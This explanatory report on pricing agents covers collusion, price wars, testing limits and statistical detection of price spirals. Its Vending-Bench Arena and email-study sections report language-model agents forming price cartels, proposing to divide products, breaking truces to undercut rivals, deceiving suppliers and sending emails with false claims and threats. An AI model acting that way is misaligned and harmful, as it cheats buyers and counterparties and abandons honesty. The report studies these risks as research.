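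### The benchmark of standard algorithms

In three of the researchers' 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms, the price didn't settle close to unit cost. Two copies of an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB) ended at the highest price, about €6.84. UCB against PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, ended at about €3.30, and PPO against an algorithm that responds to a forecast of its rival's price ended at about €4.39.

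UCB chooses the price with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The standard version involves no randomness, so two copies probably kept testing the same prices at the same time, which would have kept them from measuring the profit from undercutting.

When prices did fall, the decline often took a long time. The median time was 50,000 rounds when one of the two algorithms made full use of the rival's price. When neither did, some pairs took several million rounds.

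### One model, two designs

One of the language-model agents, which we call the raw-history agent, is rebuilt from a design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). That paper showed that such agents can keep prices above the competitive level when the sellers' products differ. In every round, the agent receives a separate record of each of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, along with notes it wrote to itself. It then answers with a single price. It is prompted to maximise long-run profit, explore different strategies and avoid anything that undermines profitability.

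The other design, the summary agent, receives a table with one row for each price it has charged, showing average sales and profit. It doesn't receive the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and software draws each round's price from this distribution. This needs far fewer calls to the model, which matters for cheap goods.

Bichler and colleagues let copies of each agent compete. With two raw-history agents, buyers kept only 15% of the gap between unit cost and €7.20, equivalent to an average price of about €6.40. With two summary agents, they kept 95%, equivalent to about €2.26. The version of the summary agent that answers every 50 rounds has the same profit-seeking instructions as the raw-history agent, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference.

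To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the raw-history agent at a time, in a market with differentiated products. Asking the agent for a distribution instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual and the competitive price. Making both changes narrowed it further. Shortening the raw history did not have a similar effect. The researchers ran each version five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

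The agents' notes fit this explanation. When agents had raw histories and could see the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When agents had summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices, only 3% to 6% did. Some raw-history agents rejected a profitable undercut because it might lead the rival to charge less later. Such notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but here prices changed along with the notes.

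### Why the summary agent's price drifts down

Suppose two summary agents each charge €7.20 in 80% of rounds and €6.94 in the rest. An agent that charges €7.20 splits the buyers if its rival does the same and sells nothing otherwise, so it earns €2,080 on average. At €6.94 it usually wins every buyer and earns about €4,450. Both tables then show €6.94 as the better price, and once both agents mostly charge it, the next lower price looks better for the same reason. An agent that goes back to a higher price sells nothing unless its rival charges at least as much in the same round.

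Bichler and colleagues wrote a small program that imitates the summary agent. For each price *k*, it calculates

score = recent profit at *k* − penalty for failed sales at *k* − penalty for being above the usual price.

The program then gives more weight to prices with higher scores but keeps much of its previous distribution. When the researchers fitted it to the agent's decisions, the penalty for failed sales was close to zero. A high price that fails to sell therefore scores poorly mainly because it earned nothing. Most of the downward drift comes from the penalty on prices above the usual one, which makes the agent slow to raise its price again. The program reproduced the agent's final price level more closely than any of the alternatives.

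A seller might still want this agent. In 2,000 rounds against each of four standard algorithms, it earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit. It undercut the algorithms while they were still trying out high prices.

### A high price for someone else to undercut

The researchers also paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that could change its distribution every round. When each agent could see the other's prices, prices were low and volatile for about 45 rounds, then rose to the top of the range. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history agent always charged €7.20. The summary agent charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds. In the rest, it charged €6.94 and won every buyer.

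The summary agent took 66% of the profit, but the raw-history agent had little to gain from retaliating. It earned about €1,730 a round by tolerating the undercuts, and would have earned €260 if both agents had charged €2.52, the top of the competitive range.

When the summary agent had no access to its rival's price, prices cycled instead. The raw-history agent held a high price, briefly undercut the summary agent to win back buyers, and then raised its price again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Nobody programmed the resets, but they resemble the price-resetting rules that repricing companies sell to Amazon sellers.

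| Agents in the market | Price in the last 100 rounds | Shares of profit |
|---|---|---|
| One raw-history, one summary, all prices visible | €7.12 | 66% to the summary agent |
| The same, with the rival's price hidden from the summary agent | €5.20 | 71% to the summary agent |
| Three raw-history | €5.20 | 42%, 34% and 23% |
| Four raw-history | €7.20 | Equal |
| Three agents, with both designs present | €2.24 to €2.36 | 89% to 100% to raw-history agents |

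Most rows show one run of 300 rounds (the last covers several set-ups with one run each), so they illustrate what can happen, not what usually does. For example, they don't show that four sellers generally charge more than three. A plausible explanation for the low prices in the last row is that resets stop working once two other sellers are undercutting each other, as on crowded Amazon listings.

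The raw-history agent also did well against simple repricing rules. It earned most of the profit when competing with a rule that always undercut the agent's last price. Another rule raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without a sale. The agent matched this rule's price exactly from the third round on, so both kept making sales, and both prices reached €7.20 in round 21.

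The high prices ended when the raw-history agent faced a better opponent, a fast learning algorithm that made full use of its rival's price. The algorithm kept its price one or two steps below the agent's and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell to about €3.80.

### Markets with different kinds of sellers

Real sellers rarely all use the same software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mathematically modeled two sellers who differed in patience or in how well they could observe each other's prices, then tested the model's predictions on language-model agents. These differences weakened collusion.

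The market with the €7.20 ceiling illustrates why patience matters. Two sellers who share the buyers at that price earn €2,600 each per round. If one cuts to €6.94 and the rival retaliates by charging unit cost forever, the seller who cut earns €4,940 once and nothing afterward. Sharing is worth €26,000 to a seller who values each round at 90% of the one before it, so that seller keeps the price high. At 40%, sharing is worth only €4,333, which is less than the €4,940 from cutting, so the seller undercuts. One impatient seller is enough to end the arrangement. Poor data have a similar effect, because a seller who often misses a rival's price cuts can't reliably punish them.

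Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, ask what happens if one seller stops using an AI agent and prices by hand. They assume that the AI agents' strategies form an equilibrium, in which none could do noticeably better by switching. They also assume that the person has no external regret, so no fixed price would have earned noticeably more in the long run. If the seller who switches was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

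(1 + ln *N*) ÷ *N*

of the highest possible price, where *N* is the number of sellers and unit cost is zero. With two sellers this limit is 85%, so the switch may hardly matter. With ten it is 33%, and with a hundred it is below 6%.

The proof uses the fact that a seller without external regret always captures a substantial part of the profit available at the going prices. In a crowded market, a typical seller earns little. If prices stayed high after such a seller switched, that seller would earn more than before. This contradicts the assumption that no seller could gain by switching, so prices must fall.

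If several sellers switch, the result no longer depends on how the AI agents behave. With *M* such sellers, the price is at most *M* ÷ *e*^(*M* − 1) times the maximum, which is 74% of the maximum for two sellers, 41% for three and 9% for five.

Collina and colleagues also describe an exception. The price can stay high with any number of sellers if the AI agents can tell which sellers have switched and change their strategies accordingly. Language models that read raw price histories might be able to do this, since the raw-history agent's greatest strength was noticing how a rival behaves. The laboratory evidence the paper cites is mixed. In two experiments, prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, but in a third, markets with both people and AI agents had lower prices than markets with only people.

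### Vending-Bench Arena

The sellers in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues could influence each other only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, sellers can also email each other. Several language models, typically four, each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They set prices, order stock, and can see what their competitors charge. Each starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, as in *Agent Bazaar*, but without the additional daily charge of 5% of its cash. A model has to close its business only after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the version in which a model runs its business without competitors.

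Language-model agents get into price wars, but they also try to stop them. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a competitor run by Gemini 3 Pro to help "keep margins healthy for everyone" by charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In an early 2026 game that Futurism covered, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agents had instructions to run a profitable business, with no mention of collusion.

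Agreements to keep prices high don't always last. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran games with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller as long as the others kept to the agreement.

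Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. It broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing up the products.

It's hard to tell from the coverage how much these deals earned. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives an average final balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure matches the model's score on Andon Labs' test without competitors.

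Newer models haven't steadily become more or less willing to collude. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back toward the earlier models in its general conduct, not only in pricing. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded in four games, although all three deceived their suppliers.

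Prices in the September games evidently didn't collapse, even without collusion:

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three made far more than their starting $500. They earned 12% to 27% less than they did without competitors, but some of that drop may come from sharing customers rather than from lower prices.

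### What 2,583 emails show about price-fixing

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed every email between competitors in 20 Arena games with 13 models. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Overall, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion.

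About 65% of these emails contained false claims, often about payments or deliveries. About 21% involved collusion, which is roughly 70 emails, or fewer than 3% of all emails. The true number may be higher, because the classifier flagged only four of the seven misaligned emails in a sample of 50 hand-labelled ones.

The study offers little evidence about prices themselves. By design, it never flagged a seller that raised, cut or matched a price on its own, so an undercutting war would not be counted in the 12.6%. A proposal to fix prices counted as misaligned even if everyone ignored it. Li and colleagues found that agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, and 32% of those in neutral ones. They didn't check whether agents charged the prices they had agreed on, and the example of Sol is a good reason not to assume that price deals are equally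 reliable.

Twelve of the models were also tested without competitors. They averaged $1,447 in profit in the Arena and $3,076 alone, and nine of the twelve earned less in the Arena. As in the September games, these results don't separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of having fewer customers.

### What favours a fall and what favours high prices

The information these agents receive is the best-supported influence on their prices. Agents given raw histories that include the rival's prices tend to keep prices high, while agents given summaries of their own results tend to let them fall. The evidence comes from repeated runs in which the researchers changed one thing at a time. But the effect depends on the opponent, since an agent given summaries also kept its price high when it could undercut the high price of an agent given raw histories.

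Seeing rivals' prices isn't enough to keep prices high, though. The firms in *Agent Bazaar* saw some of their rivals' prices and still undercut each other into bankruptcy. They also had only three days of their own results, but the short history is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because shortening the history didn't lower prices in Bichler and colleagues' study.

A more likely cause is that waiting was expensive. A raw-history agent that holds a high price and sells nothing for 20 rounds loses no money, because it has no overhead and no unsold stock. An *Agent Bazaar* firm in the same position pays for both, and would be bankrupt after 51 days even if it ordered nothing. A Vending-Bench Arena seller could pay its daily fee for 250 days, so it has much more time to wait out a price war or propose a truce.

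The type of competitor seems to matter more than the number. Four raw-history agents held the highest possible price, while three agents of mixed designs ended up close to unit cost, though each result comes from a single run. A competitor that follows a rival's prices can also be dangerous. In *CEO Arena*, the model Doubao Seed 1.8 did this and sometimes added further discounts. Its firms accounted for nine of the 16 bankruptcies, although heavy spending on other things may have contributed.

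Sellers can agree on a high price more easily by email, but each then knows exactly which price to undercut. Whether an agreement lasts depends on what happens after someone breaks it, and the published Arena results don't yet include the day-by-day prices needed to see what happens.

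## Why testing each agent alone does not reveal the problem

A seller can test a pricing agent before using it by replaying last month's market prices and checking what the agent would have charged. Suppose the agent charges 2% less than a rival whose recorded price stayed at $20. It charges $19.60 throughout, well above a unit cost of $12, and passes the test. If the live rival charges 1% less than the agent, however, both prices soon fall below cost, as in the earlier example with the same two rules. The replay missed this because recorded prices don't react to the agent's price, so it measured only one of the two factors in the loop gain.

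*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* shows how much the partner matters for language models. Its pricing agents, built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, did very well alone. With no competitor, they found the most profitable price to within 5%. An agent with instructions to maximise long-run profit then faced different competitors:

| Competitors | Final price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
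| One copy of itself | 22% |
| One copy running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One agent interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One Q-learning algorithm, still learning | 8% |
| One Q-learning algorithm that had stopped learning | 2% |
| Two copies of itself | 36% |
| Three copies of itself | 11% |
| Four copies of itself | 3% |

None of these markets collapsed, so the experiment isn't evidence of a race to the bottom. But testing the agent alone could not have distinguished the market that ended at 2% from the one that ended at 36%. Testing pairs wouldn't have been enough either, since adding a third copy raised prices and adding a fourth lowered them.

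A trial at a single firm can mislead in the same way. The paper cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. The first firm to try the software would probably have concluded that it had no effect on margins.

### Links that the owners can't see

A seller can miss the problem even if it tests its agent together with the competitor it tracks. In a constructed example, seller A tracks B, B tracks C, and C tracks A through a price-comparison site. Each charges 1% less than the seller it tracks. A's owner checks whether B reacts to A, finds it doesn't, and concludes there is no loop. But the three rules together have a loop gain of 0.99³, or about 0.970, so prices fall by 3% a round, as fast as in the two-seller example.

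Such loops are hard to avoid. If every seller in a market bases its price on one other seller's price, there must be at least one loop. A path from any seller to the one it tracks, then to the one that seller tracks, and so on, can end only at a seller who tracks nobody. If there is no such seller, the path must eventually return to one it has already passed, because the number of sellers is finite.

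Agents can also affect each other through shared data. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Within a firm, the shared data may simply be a sales forecast. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary retailer whose forecasting agent spots a TikTok trend and predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent orders enough for that surge at the current price. Meanwhile, the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as buyers lose interest. Both agents responded sensibly to the forecast, and neither sent the other a message that a tester could have found. The retailer is left with a warehouse full of consoles, which gives a discount agent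 a good reason to start cutting prices.

A common supplier can link firms that don't track each other. The RepricerExpress fault cut prices on thousands of listings without any competition between the sellers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that a few leading models may end up making decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, which could then all react to the same signal at once. If a pricing agent cuts its price by 5% when demand dips, testing it alone will show a modest cut. But if four competitors use the same model, each may make that cut and then find that its rivals are 5% cheaper too, which could prompt another round of cuts.

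### Six successful price tests

An agent that learns from sales data faces a further problem, because its competitors' learning changes the data. Suppose two firms sell the same product for $20, with a unit cost of $12 and fixed costs of $150 a day. At equal prices, each sells 50 units a day. If one charges $1 less, it sells 80 and the other sells 20.

Each firm's agent tries a price $1 lower for a few days while the rival's price stays the same, and adopts the lower price if profit rises. The agents run their tests on different days, and profit rises in both tests, so both agents adopt the lower price and then test another $1 cut.

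| Price at both firms | Each firm's daily profit before fixed costs | Same, for a firm testing a price $1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400 | $560 |
| $19 | $350 | $480 |
| $18 | $300 | $400 |
| $17 | $250 | $320 |
| $16 | $200 | $240 |
| $15 | $150 | $160 |
| $14 | $100 | $80 |

Six tests in a row correctly measure a gain, yet both firms end up at $14, where each loses $50 a day after fixed costs. The seventh test shows no gain, so the price stops falling, but neither firm can easily raise it again. An agent that went back to $15 would sell only 20 units and earn $60 before fixed costs, instead of $100.

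Researchers call such a change in the data a distributional shift, and it can also undo a mathematical guarantee. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single Q-learning agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning at once may cycle without settling.

Firms that choose between whole agents by testing them can run into the same problem. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats this choice as a game. In its invented example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. With strong models and no tool, they earn 3.91 and 4.23. But each party earns more with a cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also gains by adding the tool. If both follow their test results, each ends up with 3.90. The losses are small, but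 they occur even though each party tested its agent against the actual opponent.

### Learning that never settles

In the price-test example, at least the prices come to rest. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that learning may never settle, even in rock–paper–scissors. They simulated two players who gradually change how often they choose each move, according to the rule

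growth rate of a move's frequency = that move's expected payoff − the player's average payoff.

A win scored 1 and a loss scored −1. A tie moved a small amount from one player's score to the other's, and the researchers varied that amount. The first player always started by choosing rock half the time and splitting the other half between paper and scissors. For each tie value, the study gives detailed results for five starting points, in which the first player chose paper 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the time.

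When ties were worth nothing, all five runs followed regular patterns. Three of the five were chaotic with a tie value of 0.25, and four were with 0.5. In a chaotic run, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially, at a positive rate λ called the Lyapunov exponent. In one run λ was 0.049, so a small difference doubled about every 14 units of the model's time. At a tie value of 0.25, the run was chaotic if a player started out choosing paper 3% of the time, but regular if the player started at 4%.

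None of these runs, chaotic or regular, approached the equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. The players' results varied more from step to step than at the equilibrium, but they earned the same on average, so learning can fail to settle without lowering average earnings.

Rock–paper–scissors has only three moves, whereas a seller can choose among hundreds of prices. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two-player games with many moves and randomly generated payoffs. In the simulations that Galla and Farmer (2011) describe in an earlier version of the paper, each player had 50 moves. Every move has a score *Q*, which the player updates by

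new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + the move's expected payoff.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*). A higher α means faster forgetting, and a higher β means a stronger preference for moves that have done well.

How often learning failed to settle depended on these two settings and on how the players' payoffs were related. Players with short memories settled on a single outcome, especially if one player's gain was the other's loss. When players had long memories and unrelated payoffs, learning was typically chaotic. If their payoffs tended to rise and fall together, players with long memories did settle, but on one of a huge number of possible outcomes.

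In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the work to games with up to five players, using 500 random starting points for each combination of settings. Depending on the settings, anywhere from none to all of the runs settled. The range of settings in which learning failed to settle grew with the number of players. For very large games with unrelated payoffs, they calculated that learning settles only if α ÷ β, adjusted for the size of the game, exceeds a threshold proportional to √(*p* − 1), where *p* is the number of players, so the threshold triples when the number of players rises from two to ten.

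Pricing looks at first as if it could be chaotic. In Bertrand's model with a unit cost of zero and prices spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the correlation between the two sellers' profits across all pairs of prices is exactly −0.5. This is close to the correlation of about −0.6 at which Galla and Farmer found the most complex chaos, among players with long memories.

But prices have an order that random payoffs lack. A price of $19.99 usually earns almost the same as $19.98, so what an agent learns about one price also applies to nearby prices. Most of the pairs of learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested settled at prices close to unit cost. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025. Pricing agents that learn could therefore behave chaotically, but there is little evidence that this is common.

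A race to the bottom doesn't require chaos. When two repricers use fixed percentages, anyone who knows both rules can calculate every future price. Chaos would matter more for the reliability of tests, because if a result can change when an agent starts with 3% instead of 4%, one test run is little help in predicting the next.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a market has ten agent designs, and several sellers may use the same one. The number of different groups of *k* sellers that can form from *n* designs is

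(*n* + *k* − 1)! ÷ [*k*! × (*n* − 1)!].

For ten designs, this gives 55 pairs and 715 groups of four. Testing each design alone takes ten tests and covers none of them.

If each design has three common settings, there are effectively 30 designs, and the number of possible groups of four rises from 715 to 40,920. Updates also make test results out of date. Each design appears in 220 of the original 715 groups, so when one supplier changes its model, almost a third of those results no longer apply.

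Running each group once isn't enough, because agents that learn or use language models can behave differently each time. If a group fails in one run out of 100, three runs have a 3% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs per group, or almost 214,000 runs for all 715 groups.

A computer could easily do this many runs with simple repricers, but language models would take far more computing time. The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took more than 2,000 hours of computing for ten main set-ups and some further checks. Even at 100 hours per set-up, about half that average, testing all 715 groups once would take more than 70,000 hours.

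Testers therefore have to choose which groups of agents to run together. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately adding faults and difficult events to a simulation, which finds rare failures better than repeating normal conditions many times. They also suggest multiplying the simulation's failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and the real world. But if the simulation leaves out the agent that would start the fall in prices, the measured failure rate is zero, and multiplying it by a safety factor still gives zero.

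The greater obstacle is that sellers don't know their rivals' prompts, rules or settings. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their agents together but that commercial secrecy could prevent it. Competitors who exchanged pricing rules for these tests would also be sharing the sort of information that makes antitrust authorities suspicious.

### Groups of well-behaved agents

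Research on multi-agent risk treats these problems as part of a wider pattern, which Reid and colleagues sum up as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report covers agents within one organisation, so it applies more directly to a firm's own pricing and discount agents than to competing sellers. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and also warn of failures that local checks may miss.

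Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when each is capable, faithfully follows its owner's wishes, and has goals very similar to the others'. They distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as in a market. By these definitions, a price war is a conflict and a cartel is collusion. Making pricing agents more cooperative could therefore make price wars rarer but cartels more common.

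The report's best-known example of runaway feedback comes from finance. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. This crash happened in a real market and caused real losses, but the report acknowledges that most evidence in this field comes from small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. The evidence strongly supports the general claim that runaway feedback can happen, but doesn't establish how often it does.

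### What a seller can foresee

Price wars can sometimes be anticipated. In 1998, long before most sellers had repricing software, researchers used simple models to predict price wars between software agents. Galla and Farmer argue that a few properties of a game and its players are enough to predict whether the players' strategies will settle as they learn, even if the path is unpredictable.

For a simple repricer, a well-designed test of one agent can reveal a lot. The tester enters a rival's price of $20 and then one of $10. If the agent responds with $19.60 and $9.80, its rule has no anchor, and no floor stopped it from pricing below a $12 unit cost. The tester can also calculate that, against a single rival that follows the agent's price, prices will fall if the rival charges less than about 2.04% above it (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.0204), as any rival that matches or undercuts would. The replay at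 the start missed the danger because the recorded price never moved far from $20.

Two test prices reveal much less about a language-model agent, because its response can depend on its notes, the history it receives and how the seller asks for a price. Testing any agent alone also can't show whether a dangerous rival already sells the same product, or when such a rival will turn on its repricer.

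## Detecting a price spiral before losses mount

A seller can't know in advance which agents its own will interact with, so it has to notice a falling price while there is still time to act. In the earlier example of two repricers with percentage rules, the seller had a little over four hours before the price fell below cost.

### What to record

For each sale, the seller should record the net price after every discount and the margin at that day's unit cost, because list prices leave out coupons. The same record should include refunds and store credits. In Anthropic's office shop, both grew when the supervising agent cut back on discounts.

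Each price change needs a log entry too, with the time, the agent that made the change and what the agent had observed. The owner can't learn much from seeing only a cut from $19.60 to $19.02, but can see that the agent was following a rival if the entry also shows that the rival had just gone to $19.40.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend logging each agent's actions, messages, intermediate outputs and context. They also recommend giving every copy of an agent its own ID, so that a seller who runs the same repricer on two marketplaces can tell which copy cut a price. But they warn that even a complete log may not identify a culprit, because many individually reasonable actions can together cause harm. For example, each logged action in a price spiral may look reasonable.

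The written reasoning of a language-model agent may not help much either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares what such agents wrote about their prices with what drove those prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level even though its reasoning matched its behaviour more closely than any other model's. The study is about high prices, but the problem is probably the same when prices fall. An agent that writes "the rival is cheaper, so I will charge 2% less" explains its price accurately without warning of a spiral.

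### Four signals in one falling price

In the earlier example, the price starts at $20 and is multiplied by 0.9702 each round, so it is $17.19 after five rounds. The unit cost is $12.

The simplest signal is the share of price changes that are cuts, which is 100% in this example. But five cuts in a row are weak evidence of a spiral. In Musolff's Amazon data, 78% of price changes were cuts, although prices hadn't collapsed. If each change independently had a 78% chance of being a cut, five in a row would happen 29% of the time. Twenty in a row would happen 0.7% of the time, but by then the price in the example would be below cost.

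The trend in the logarithm of the net price is more informative, because equal percentage cuts become equal steps. The natural logarithm of the price falls from 2.996 to 2.844 in five rounds, or by about 0.0303 a round. The seller can therefore estimate the loop gain as *e*^(−0.0303), or about 0.970, without knowing either agent's rule.

The seller can also check whether the rival's price changes soon after its own and is always the same multiple of the seller's. Finding that its own price is always 0.98 times the rival's last price only confirms the rule the seller chose. If each price follows the other, there is a loop. Eisen worked out the loop behind *The Making of a Fly* this way, from two ratios that stayed the same day after day.

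The last signal shows how urgent the problem is:

rounds left = ln(unit cost ÷ net price) ÷ ln(loop gain).

For a price of $17.19 and a unit cost of $12, this gives 11.9, so the price will fall below cost in the twelfth round, three hours from now at 15 minutes a round. If the break-even price is $15, the seller will start losing money overall in five rounds. If every buyer has a 10% coupon, the net price is already $15.47 and will fall below unit cost in nine rounds instead of twelve.

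### Spotting algorithmic sellers from outside

A seller can usually see a rival's prices but not its software. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, developed a way to infer the software from the prices. They recorded prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, during about three months in 2014 and six weeks in 2015.

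For each seller of each product, they compared the seller's price over time with the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own price. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two series always rise and fall together. They counted a seller as algorithmic if the correlation was at least 0.7 and statistically significant, and if the seller had changed that price at least 20 times.

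This method identified 543 sellers. They made up 2.4% of all sellers, but 38% of those who had changed a price at least 20 times. Lowering the threshold to ten changes would raise the count to 918, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The researchers had no list of sellers known to use pricing software, so they couldn't measure how often the method was wrong.

Products with algorithmic sellers had much less stable prices. Over six weeks, the price of the most visible offer stayed the same for 20% of products without such sellers, compared with 2% of products with them. But algorithmic sellers didn't necessarily drop to the lowest price they would accept. In one example, a seller willing to go as low as $12 charged up to 40% more most of the time.

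Correlation alone doesn't show who follows whom, because two sellers who both follow Amazon will seem to follow each other. An outside observer also can't always trust the order of the price changes, which should otherwise settle the question. Chen and colleagues found that old prices sometimes reappeared briefly after a change, probably because a new price can take up to 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's systems. Some repricers complete a whole round of price changes in that time.

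The marketplace operator can see much more because it receives every seller's changes directly. Reid and colleagues recommend that operators of shared markets monitor all participants together, for example by looking for prices that move in step. An operator could also find loops that run through a third seller, which may not be visible to any of the owners.

### How noise delays the alarm

The price in the example falls by the same percentage every round. Real prices also move up and down as coupons expire and other sellers react, so a single 3% drop may not signal a spiral. Factories have a similar problem detecting when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment. One solution is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026) explains it step by step in *Statistical Process Control*.

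To detect a falling price, the seller updates a running total *C* after every round:

new *C* = max(0, old *C* + *d* ÷ σ − *k*).

Here *d* is the fall in the logarithm of the net price during the round, and is negative if the price rose. σ is the standard deviation of these changes in normal times. Subtracting *k* pulls the total, *C*, back toward zero when nothing is wrong. Because *C* can't go below zero, a quiet month doesn't delay the alarm when a fall begins. The alarm goes off when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. A common choice is *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

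If σ is 3%, the example's price falls by about one standard deviation a round. Each round then adds about 0.5 to the total, which reaches 5 after ten rounds. Random variation can shorten or lengthen this delay. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average delays, and the table applies them to the $20 price.

| Normal variation per round (σ) | Average rounds to alarm | Time at 15 minutes a round | Price on trend by then |
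|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4.0 | 1 h | $17.72 |
| 3% | 10.4 | 2 h 36 min | $14.61 |
| 6% | 38.0 | 9 h 30 min | $6.34 |

In the quietest market, the alarm comes about three hours before the price drops below the break-even price of $15. With 3% variation, the price is already below $15 when the alarm comes. With 6%, the alarm comes five hours after the price drops below $15.

These settings also produce one false alarm every 465 rounds on average, or about one every five days for a single product. A seller with 1,000 products would get roughly 200 a day. The test watches for both rises and falls, and watching only for falls would halve the number. Raising *h* from 5 to 10 would then reduce false alarms to less than one a day, by Bourazas's approximation. But with 3% variation, the average delay would double to about 20 rounds, and the price would have fallen to $10.81 by then.

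These averages assume that each change is independent of the one before, which is unlikely when repricers react to each other. In an example from Bourazas, a moderate tendency for similar values to follow one another shortened the time between false alarms from 200 rounds to 38. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern first, then apply the test to the differences between the actual values and the model's predictions.

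A simpler alarm goes off after any single change of more than three standard deviations. It takes 44 rounds on average to catch a decline of one standard deviation a round, so it is nearly useless against a slow spiral. But it would immediately catch a £12.99 board game listed at 1p, so it makes sense to use both alarms.

When the cumulative-sum alarm goes off, the last round in which the total was zero gives an estimate of when the fall began, which shows the owner where to start reading the log. After correcting the price, the owner can restart the total at 2.5 instead of zero. This shortens the average detection delay from 10.4 rounds to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more common. Faster detection is useful here because the loop may still be running, as it was after someone corrected the price of *The Making of a Fly*.

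### Falling prices that are not spirals

A clearance sale that cuts a product from $20 to $15 in one step will set off either alarm, even though nothing is wrong. If staff mark planned sales in the log, the test can skip those price changes. It should resume as soon as the sale ends, because two sellers who match each other's prices can get stuck at the sale price.

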